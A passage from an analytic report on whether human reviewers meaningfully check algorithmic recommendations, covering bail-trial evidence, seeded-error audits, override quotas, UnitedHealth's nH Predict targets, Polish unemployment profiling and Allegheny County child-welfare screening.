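| Man professor | 3 | Professor (right) | Creates an error |

The other two biographies were of a female professor and a male teacher, and the recommendations for both were right. Someone who always followed the model would therefore get eight of the 14 right. Someone who distrusted stereotypes and overrode one recommendation in each row would correct two errors but make two new ones, and so would also get eight right.

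The same four overrides would make the results look much fairer. A person who always followed the model would mistake three of the four women professors for teachers but none of the three men, a gap in error rates of 75 percentage points. With the overrides, the person would mistake two of the women and one of the men for teachers, and the gap would be about 17 points. Schoeffer and colleagues observed a shift in this direction when they highlighted gendered words. When they highlighted job-related words, people accepted more of the stereotyped recommendations, and the gap widened.

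A lender that adds explanations and sees a smaller gap between groups should also check the catch rate, the share of the model's mistakes that loan officers find. The gap may have narrowed because officers found more mistakes or because they spread the mistakes more evenly. Spreading them more evenly might still be worthwhile if the old errors fell mainly on one group, but just as many applicants would get the wrong decision.

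In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, visible grades for gender did not make people override more, possibly because the HR and banking professionals earned more for picking productive applicants. They could therefore treat gender as useful information even if they disliked using it. The lay participants also had a bonus for accuracy, but a word like "husband" has no obvious connection with being a professor.

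### Letting people adjust the answer

Human involvement may also affect whether people use software at all. Sele and Chugunova describe an experiment on this in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on the Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021, 292 students at the technical university ETH used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers had matched the two sources so that their estimates were almost identical, and told the students that the two were equally accurate on average.

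When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model over the human source 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. Among the students who could adjust, predictions that started from the model's estimate seemed less accurate than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

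The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes. An official who behaved like this would be more likely to correct a payment that was €10 too low than one that was €500 too low. The study's design probably explains part of the result, because the students had little beyond a short profile, which gave no warning when a person's score was far from what it suggested. An official who can open a claimant's payslips has a better chance of noticing a large error. The finding therefore applies most directly to reviewers who see only the information the software has already used.

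Sele and Chugunova describe a trade-off between uptake and accuracy. Adding a human reviewer might make an agency's staff more willing to use a system but make its results less accurate. Sele and Chugunova expect the balance to depend on how reliable the software is and how much expertise the reviewer has.

### From known answers to real consequences

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and randomly assigned what each participant saw, so they could measure catch rates directly and be fairly confident that the recommendation or the explanation caused the difference. They could not reproduce the pressures of a job or the facts that a reviewer may know and the software doesn't. Small design choices can also affect the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, cite a well-known experiment in which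 ordinary people predicted reoffending quite well. Participants were told after each case whether they had been right, which no judge is. In later experiments without that feedback, people did considerably worse.

Courts let researchers study real decisions with serious consequences. In the United States, many judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial. Some courts allow judges to consider only whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, which gives researchers a standard for judging overrides. But nobody can observe what people kept in jail would have done if released, just as lenders can't observe whether applicants they refused would have repaid. Researchers have to fill this gap with a clever study design or an assumption, and their conclusions depend on how reliable it is.

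### A trial that hid half the recommendations

The study with the strongest design is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Man and Machine* calls it the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessments in judicial decisions, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, likewise reports no known earlier trial of risk scores. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is an old-fashioned points score based on age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit.

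Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The researchers calculated the recommendation every time but showed it to the judge in only about half the cases, chosen at random. The counts they publish give these rates:

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision differs from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
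| Judge sets a signature bond although the PSA recommends cash bail | 57% of such cases | 48% of such cases |
| Judge sets cash bail although the PSA recommends a signature bond | 15% of such cases | 11% of such cases |
| Judge sets cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the software in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation, and in about three-quarters of cases after seeing it. An auditor with only the right-hand column would see just the second figure and might suspect heavy reliance, but showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. It hardly changed how often the judge set cash bail, so it mainly affected who had to pay.

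A benefit office could copy this design by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of claims. That would measure the software's average influence without asking officials to record a first judgment each time, but it would not show which individual decisions the software had changed.

The trial also solves the problem of missing outcomes, at least for comparing the judge with and without the score. The judge can make two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved. The second is invisible in any one case. But everyone who would have behaved gets either a signature bond or cash bail, and random assignment makes the share of such people the same in both groups, apart from chance. It therefore cancels out when the groups are compared:

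change in errors = change in (signature bond, misbehaved) − change in (signature bond, behaved)

Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the judge gives 750 signature bonds in both. Without the score, 150 of the 750 misbehave and 600 don't. With the score, 130 misbehave and 620 don't. The judge has given 20 fewer signature bonds to people who misbehave and 20 more to people who behave, so 20 fewer people must have faced cash bail needlessly. Errors have fallen by 40 in total, even though nobody knows which of the people on cash bail would have behaved. The calculation assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw the score, since knowing might change how they act.

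In the real data, showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. A separate analysis of overrides found no sign that the judge had become better at choosing which recommendations to override. These are interim results from one county, where the same judge decided cases with and without the score and may have learned to anticipate it.

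Following the PSA automatically would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved. This is partly because the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. A more lenient threshold might have narrowed the difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues also report that a large language model would have made worse decisions than the judge. That test replaced the judge with the model instead of giving the judge its advice, and it dates from 2024, so it is poor evidence about how people would use recommendations from current models.

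### The one judge in ten who beat the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) judged the judges they studied in a large mid-Atlantic city less favorably. The city's pretrial agency had used risk scores since the mid-2000s, and the study covered a version in use from 2016 to early 2020. This version was also a points score. It rated each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest separately, each from 1 to 6.

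A judge can override a score because she predicts risk differently or because she wants to release more people than the score's designers did. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, a judge might release 500 of 600 defendants, and 90 of those released (18%) might miss court or be arrested again. If she had released the 500 with the lowest scores, 78 (15.6%) would have done so. Her choices therefore raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking and only preferred a higher release rate would show no difference.

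The researchers had to estimate the figure of 78 because it includes some people the judge detained. They relied on the court's near-random assignment of cases. Some judges released almost everyone at a given level of risk, so the researchers could use the trend from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what would happen if all such defendants went free. Without this step, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Several ways of extending the trend gave similar results, but the finding still depends on extending it.

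By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and misconduct rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random, like Team B in the earlier example. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, but they may be only a few judges, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the sample size as 62.

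The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so override rates, even broken down by risk score, would not have identified the better judges. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the file. They also detained more low-risk people after a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to race and other demographic factors, while the better judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

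The better judges did not differ from the others in years of experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court that automated the decision would reduce misconduct on average but lose the contribution of the best judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges to concentrate on the facts that matter, but nobody in this study tried that. To identify the best judges and give them more freedom, a court would need outcome data on many cases for each judge.

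The results from the two places conflict less than they seem to, because Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations at its own, harsher threshold, while the mid-Atlantic comparison held the release rate equal. The tools and the judges also differed. Neither result supports a general claim that people or scores are better at this task.

### Blame and the marginal case

Good overrides are harder to tell from bad ones at sentencing, because judges may consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarized by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges there often departed from the score's recommendations, and that their departures varied with the offender's age, marital status, employment and race. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more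 lenient sentences, but Black offenders received longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest bias against an out-group as a possible cause of the racial difference.

Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that always following the Virginia tool's recommendations for diversion would have reduced imprisonment and slightly raised reoffending. Their simulation assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had noticed real signs of danger that the score missed, the increase in reoffending would have been larger.

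The tool's influence declined over time, as it did among the Kentucky judges in Stevenson's earlier study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this and from the high override rates elsewhere that fears of automation bias in courts are exaggerated. That may be true of judges, who have clear authority to disagree with a score, but it is a poor guide to how an official will act with sixty claims to clear and a supervisor tracking how many are done.

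Even judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, a much larger effect than the Dane County average. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can deflect some of the blame by pointing out that the software had recommended release. A recommendation could therefore change the decision even if the judge learned nothing about the defendant from it.

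## Direct tests of whether reviewers check

Most offices can't run a randomised trial like the one in Dane County, but they can test their own reviewers. The most direct way is to give reviewers recommendations that someone else already knows are wrong.

### Planting errors in the queue

A seeded error is a recommendation known to be wrong that an office places among real cases. For the unemployment scheme, an expert could invent a claimant whose payslips cover fourteen months but whose contributions record shows eleven, check with a colleague that the law requires the claim to be granted, and attach a recommendation to refuse it. The file then goes into an official's ordinary queue. The share of seeded errors that officials override estimates their catch rate.

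Even a small test can expose a review that hardly exists. Suppose officials miss all 30 seeded errors. If their true catch rate were *c*, the chance of this would be (1 − c)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *c* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − c)³⁰ = 0.05, so c = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The office can be fairly confident that its officials catch fewer than one error in ten. But 30 cases are too few to measure the catch rate precisely when a review works. If officials catch 18 of the 30, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 41% to 77%. Catching 180 out of 300 would narrow the range to between 54% and 66%. If 30 officials got one case each, the office can estimate only the catch rate of the group as a whole.

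The office also has to plant invented cases with correct recommendations, because an official who rejects anything unusual would catch every seeded error. The office can use these cases to estimate the false override rate. Ghanem (2026) calls for matched controls of this kind in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on automated software security.

The test should not harm any real person. Using an invented claimant removes most of the risk, but an official might still telephone a real employer, or the system might send a payment. Each planted case therefore needs a marker, hidden from the official, that stops the payment and letter systems from sending anything out. Someone outside the team should keep the list of planted cases and withdraw each one as soon as the official has decided it. Planting a wrong recommendation in a real claim is riskier, because a missed error would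 harm the claimant unless someone intercepted the decision.

Airport security uses a similar technique called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener a message that it was a test. The test delays the passenger very little. A benefit claim takes longer and involves more people, so the office has more to safeguard when it runs such a test.

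Seeded errors may be easier to spot than the software's own, since an expert is likely to plant mistakes that an expert would notice. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would reveal this:

ρ = miss rate on the software's own errors ÷ miss rate on seeded errors

If officials miss 40% of the seeded errors but 60% of the software's own errors, the ratio is 1.5 and the test understates how often they miss the software's errors. Ghanem reports no experiment, so nobody should assume a typical value. He also advises keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly.

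Seeding can also change how people work. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant while an automated system was reliably right and recovered their vigilance when its reliability varied. Officials who know that some cases are planted may therefore check more carefully, but their catch rate could fall again if the tests stopped. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on a system became less able to detect even obvious errors. So a new official who passes the test during training should take it again after several months of receiving sound recommendations from the system.

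### Recording a judgment first

Seeded errors don't show how often the software changes an official's mind. To measure that, the office can use the researchers' method described earlier and have officials decide a random sample of claims before they see the recommendation.

Suppose officials do this for 200 claims and switch to the software's answer in 21 of them. If experts find that 12 of the switches corrected a mistake and 9 introduced one, the software changed 10.5% of the decisions but increased the number of correct ones by only three.

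The test fails if officials treat the first answer as a formality. An official who knows he will see the software's answer may guess first and think about the claim only afterwards. If he then switches his answer, he will wrongly appear to have deferred to the software. To discourage guessing, the office could make the first answer final for a randomly chosen half of the sample, and tell the official whether his answer is final only after he has given it.

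The procedure may also improve the review. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a machine when they had to form a judgment before seeing its answer. If the same happens here, officials will rely less on the software in the sampled claims than in their ordinary work, and the office will underestimate the software's usual influence.

### Reviewing agreements a second time

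Experts who re-decide a sample of cases where the first official agreed with the recommendation should not see the recommendation or the official's decision. The sample should also include some overrides, so that the experts can't assume the official agreed.

The experts' own mistakes are a serious problem when errors are rare. Team A, in the earlier example, left 320 errors among 9,336 agreements, or 3.4%. At that rate, a sample of 600 agreements would contain about 21 errors. Experts who are right 97% of the time would identify about 20 of these, but they would also object to about 17 sound decisions. An office that counted all 37 disagreements as missed errors would overstate the true number by about 16.

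A third person should therefore settle the disagreements, which is practical because there are only 37. If that person confirms 20 errors, the office can estimate that officials missed about 311 among all the agreements. Team A corrected 480 errors, so the estimated catch rate is 61%, close to the true 60%.

Blind review cannot find an error that both reviewers make. If the claimant never sent her payslips, the second expert will see the same eleven months as the first official and refuse the claim too. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Two officials with the same training and file are likely to miss some of the same things too.

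### Decisions too quick to include a check

Review time can prove that an official did not check a case, but not that he did. The office has experts time a competent check, which for an unemployment claim might mean opening the payslips, adding up the months and comparing the total with the database. If the fastest sound check takes four minutes, an official who refuses a claim one minute after opening the file cannot have checked it, unless he or a colleague had worked on it earlier. The useful figure is the share of decisions made in less than the minimum time. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, but the median could be acceptable even if many decisions were made in seconds.

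CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* cites a ProPublica review that found doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months. A lawsuit alleges that a system called PxDx let them reject claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article by a critic of insurers. If the allegation is true, the doctors did not have time to read the patient's records for each of those claims.

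Most figures are harder to interpret. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a tool that the insurer UnitedHealthcare approved in April 2021. In tests, the tool had shortened the average review by six to ten minutes, although a doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence. As with the Canadian pay assistant, reviewers may have saved time by searching less or by checking less. Finding out which would require measuring how long proper verification takes.

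### What appeals leave out

Appeals give an office a second opinion on some of its decisions without requiring it to draw a sample, but people choose whether to appeal, so the appealed decisions are not a random sample. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to nursing facilities. Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, summarises the results for 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

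Out of 1,000 denials, then, 180 led to an appeal and 171 to a reversal, while 820 went uncontested. The share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if all the uncontested denials were right, to about 99%, if they were all wrong. The appeals can't narrow this range. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but some are too ill to try. A reversal may also depend on a document that the first reviewer never received, in which case it isn't evidence that the reviewer failed to check.

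This problem affects the "90% error rate" that a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the owner of UnitedHealthcare, attributes to an algorithm called nH Predict. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those numbers, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which is very little evidence about the other 9,980 denials.

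An organisation could also lower its reversal rate without making better decisions. The Senate staff report describes a UnitedHealthcare working group that met in December 2022 to explore whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct weak denials before sending them. It could also approve requests from patients likely to appeal and deny similar requests from everyone else.

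### Which cases reach a person

All these measures depend on how the organisation chooses cases for human review. Some systems send a case to a reviewer only if the model seems uncertain. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested a hypothetical rule of this kind using 1,200 questions that members of the British parliament had put to the prime minister. GPT-4o, an older language model from OpenAI, sorted the questions into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups, and Yorke compared its answers with labels from human coders.

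The rule flagged any answer with a score below 0.99. Depending on the set-up, it would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers to a person, although accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%. The last row of this table follows from the published figures, counting any difference from the human label as an error:

| | Default set-up | Model reasons step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
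| Accuracy of all answers | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy of unflagged answers | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of all errors that a reviewer would see | about 65% | less than 3% |

The share of all errors that a reviewer corrects is the share that reach him multiplied by his catch rate. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors he sees would correct about 39% of all errors under the default set-up and less than 2% under the other. Errors planted directly in his queue would give a catch rate of 60% under both. An office should therefore plant some errors earlier, before the software decides which cases need a person.

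The override rate also changes. A perfect reviewer who saw every answer under the default set-up would override about 30% of them, but about 55% of the flagged ones. His average review time would probably rise too, because the flagged cases are harder.

Sending a person only the cases on which several models disagree has a similar weakness. In Yorke's test, there were 191 questions on which all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. A reviewer who saw only the disputed questions would have missed these. The human coders may have been wrong about some of them, since a question can fit more than one topic.

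Yorke's experiment shows that an office can almost eliminate human review by changing a prompt, without changing the threshold in its policy. It doesn't show that step-by-step reasoning makes models overconfident, because her scores are not reliable measures of confidence. When the model reasons before answering, the software may read the score before the model has reached its final answer. Yorke also did not observe any reviewers.

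Ghanem hypothesizes that, when volumes are high, people who carefully audit a sample will find more errors than people who must approve every action. He also describes what would refute this hypothesis.

### The nH Predict target

Managers can also influence reviewers by rewarding them for reaching particular results. The best-documented example is naviHealth, which manages care for Medicare Advantage insurers and was bought by UnitedHealth in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company for the health news site STAT, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their articles.

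NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of about six million others and forecasts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. A case manager runs the forecast, collects the medical records and either asks for more time or recommends ending payment. A doctor employed by the company makes the final decision.

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, case managers had a target in 2022 of keeping stays within 3% of the forecast. In 2023 the company tightened this to less than 1%. It measured this across all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay for 101. If one needed five extra days, the other nine stays would have to total at least four days less than forecast.

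The 2023 target also counted patients who left early because they had to return to hospital, so the figure could improve because a patient's health had got worse. For example, a patient with a ten-day forecast who went back after three days would free up seven days for the others.

Former case managers said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, and that the company refused most of their requests for extensions. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals that included the length of stay, as well as deadlines for paperwork. Another case manager, who had 27 patients and as many as 40 in one week, said it was impossible to handle them all properly.

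UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It said that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's coverage criteria, and that it considers many factors when judging staff. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several metrics. If case managers missed the target, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look into the reasons, but the company would not apply it to an individual patient's care.

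The company therefore disputes claims about how it used the target, but not that the target existed. The account of how managers enforced it rests largely on internal documents and interviews with three former employees. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, according to the Senate staff report. Those figures cover requests for advance approval, so they don't measure how the later target affected patients already in a nursing facility.

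More evidence may come from the lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce performance, pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for naviHealth's care coordinators and for the medical directors who make these recommendations. The company does not have to produce the data, rules or source code behind nH Predict. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how managers treated staff who departed from a forecast, but not how the software produced the forecast. The court did not rule on whether the company uses nH Predict to decide coverage. The same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set new deadlines for evidence and for the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of a wider group.

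A target like this makes several of the measures unreliable. If payment stops on the forecast date and patients leave because of it, the forecast will look accurate even if they were not well enough to go. Case managers who expect a refusal may stop asking for extensions, so the doctors see fewer cases where a colleague disagrees with the forecast. Fear of a supervisor can have the same effect without a numerical target, as it did in Polish job centres.

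### Requiring overrides

The opposite danger is an override quota. A quota set too high creates more errors than it removes, as the earlier example of a 10% minimum showed, and a reasonable quota can become too high when the software improves. Suppose a manager requires every team to match Team A's override rate of 6.64%, and an update then reduces the software's errors from 8% to 2%. In 10,000 cases, the software now makes 200 wrong recommendations, but reviewers must override 664. Reviewers who corrected every error would still have to reverse 464 correct recommendations, leaving more than twice as many wrong decisions as the software would make alone.

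Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they would choose the overrides that cause them the least trouble. An official who needs three more overrides by Friday could refuse claimants who seem unlikely to appeal, or grant doubtful claims, since nobody appeals against a payment. If the office counted small changes as overrides, the official could alter a few amounts by a euro.

Officials can also game targets for the other measures. If they must catch seeded errors, they will warn each other about them, and if they must spend four minutes on a file, they can leave it open while they do something else. A manager who wants more checking would do better to give each official fewer cases and have experts re-decide a random sample, since neither step rewards officials for agreeing or disagreeing with the software.

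## Welfare and employment services

Polish job centres recorded one of the lowest override rates known in public administration. Staff had good reasons to accept what the software proposed, even though the job centres had no numerical target like naviHealth's. They could also change the result in ways that never appeared in the statistics.

### How Poland scored unemployed people

*Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports that Polish job centres assigned unemployed people to one of three "profiles of assistance" from 27 May 2014 to 15 June 2019. They used a simple points score, without machine learning. The labour ministry hoped the score would direct scarce money by uniform criteria and make decisions less subjective.

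The software filled in eight of the questionnaire's 24 questions, such as age, sex, education and time out of work, from existing records. A job centre employee, called a client counsellor, asked the rest in an interview and ticked prepared answers on a screen that the unemployed person could not see. Each answer scored zero to eight points towards one of two totals, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" for work. The software weighted the totals, compared them with fixed cut-offs and recommended a profile.

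People in profile I, whom the ministry considered easiest to employ, mainly received job offers. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised work. People in profile III could join only a few special programmes, which many job centres did not run. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

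The ministry had adjusted the formula to put preset shares of unemployed people in each profile. It first aimed for 60% in profile II and 20% in each of the others, then changed the targets to 70% and 15%, which it expected to affect the profiles of more than a tenth of unemployed people. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) examined the ministry's documents in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* and concluded that the designers had fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses. A catch rate is hard to define here because nobody had established which profile was right for a given person.

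### Where "just under 1 in 100" comes from

Counsellors could change any profile the software recommended, so the share they changed is an override rate as defined in this report. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that early on they changed the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* gives the original figure, from ministry data, as 0.58% of all profiling cases. The 2021 article gives a matching figure, with 99.4% of profiles accepted in the first six months.

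Overrides were unevenly spread. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that 49.3% of counsellors changed at least one profile, while Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues report that 51.7% changed none and that 32% of offices recorded no changes. The two shares of counsellors add up to 101%, so they can't describe exactly the same group, but by either figure about half of counsellors never changed a profile.

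Some counsellors would have made no changes by chance. If each had profiled 234 people, the average caseload in 2014, and all had been equally willing to override, about 26% would have changed nothing. The actual share was about twice that. Many counsellors may have profiled fewer people, which would explain part of the difference, but some were probably much more willing than others to override.

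The software made changing a profile more work than accepting it. Counsellors had to type a justification only if they changed the profile, and the ministry could inspect what they wrote. When making a change, they also saw a highlighted warning that the system recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

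The interview times support the first explanation. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than four minutes. These times include asking the questions and entering the answers, so counsellors can have had little time left to consider whether the profile suited the person. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions at all.

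Overrides probably became more common later, but counsellors still changed fewer than 4% of profiles. In 2019, researchers surveyed one employee in each of 190 job centres and asked what they did when a result seemed wrong:

| Response when the profile seemed wrong | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Always corrected it | 18% |
| Mostly corrected it | 40% |
| Corrected it in half the cases | 9% |
| Mostly left it | 24% |
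| Never corrected it | 9% |

If "mostly" means three-quarters of the time, these employees corrected nearly 60% of the results they doubted. A 4% override rate would then mean they doubted only about 7% of profiles. Yet in a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, described by Flaszyńska, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed.

Several explanations could reconcile these figures. Employees may have exaggerated how often they corrected results. They may have objected more to the limits on what each profile allowed than to the profiles themselves, since 87.8% of job centres considered the permitted forms of help inappropriate. They may also have changed results without using the override option, and interviews with counsellors show that some did.

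### Changing the answer before the software scored it

One question, about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers. They did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although counsellors heard both repeatedly. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" if a homeless person's only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was personal hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score.

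Counsellors also had to turn conditional answers into definite ones. They had to decide quickly, for example, whether someone who would move abroad for a good enough salary was "ready" to go abroad. Because each answer carried points, a counsellor could change the recommended profile by choosing a different answer. The software would then record that the counsellor had agreed with its recommendation.

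The low override rate therefore doesn't show that the software made the decisions alone. It also doesn't put an upper limit on the share of errors that counsellors corrected, as an override rate usually does, because counsellors might have prevented some errors while entering the answers. They might also have introduced errors, since nobody checked whether the homeless person's real problem was competition.

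Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, reach a similar conclusion from interviews, documents and statistics. Staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and some worked around it without openly correcting it. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on their oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier research had concentrated on automation bias, the mental habits that lead people to rely too much on software. Counsellors in Poland had no more than five minutes for the interview, and training them to resist automation bias would not have changed that.

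### An interview nobody could review

The workarounds also left a false account of the interview in the provenance record. The system stored the answer the counsellor ticked, so an auditor could have traced profile III back to "too much competition" and recalculated the score correctly without learning that the person was homeless.

This problem came up at Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, where the Commissioner for Human Rights, the country's ombudsman, argued that people needed an adequate way to challenge their profiles. According to Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r., sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the minister responded that an appeal body would have to assess a conversation with no audio or video recording, and in effect do the profiling again. The minister added that people could ask the job centre for a new profile at any time.

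The judges held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. They struck down a different part of the scheme, in which parliament had let the minister determine by regulation how job centres set the profiles, including what personal data they used. The constitution required a statute for this. The ruling helped to end profiling but did not settle whether counsellors genuinely reviewed the profiles.

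The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, found that in most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some interview questions, and the suggested answers were open to different interpretations. The auditors warned that this could give people the wrong profile. Profiling has been abolished, but Flaszyńska reports that job centres may still use the questionnaire as an optional interview aid.

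### Child-abuse calls in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with their software far more often. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses county records to score calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The score estimates the risk of later events, such as the county removing the child from home within two years. A call screener considers the score alongside the caller's allegation, which the model does not use, and recommends whether to investigate. For the highest scores, investigation was the default and a supervisor had to approve any exception.

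A technical fault in the live system miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. This created something like an accidental test with seeded errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the correct scores with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

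The study suggests that if a call should have scored 8 but the screen showed 18, screeners would be less likely to pursue it than a call that truly scored 18. They may not have noticed any error, because they could reach that decision by reading the family's history and the allegation. This hardly matters for an accountability test, since the county wants reviewers to form their own view of the case.

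The faulty scores in the study weren't assigned at random, so the affected calls may have differed from the others. The study also counted a score as "wrong" only if it differed from the model's intended output, which could itself be a poor prediction for a particular child. The result therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers catch the model's ordinary mistakes, which may be harder to spot than a miscalculated input about a family whose records are available.

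*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on four years of a county's screening decisions and interviews with its staff. It estimates that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of calls it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The screeners said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

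*An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, Associated Press, 2022) cites research finding that staff disagreed with the algorithm's scores about one-third of the time. County officials called the research "hypothetical" and said staff could always override the tool. They had a point, since the algorithm never made these decisions alone. To estimate what it would have decided, researchers had to convert a score from 1 to 20 into a yes or no, and the size of the gap they found depends on the cut-off they chose.

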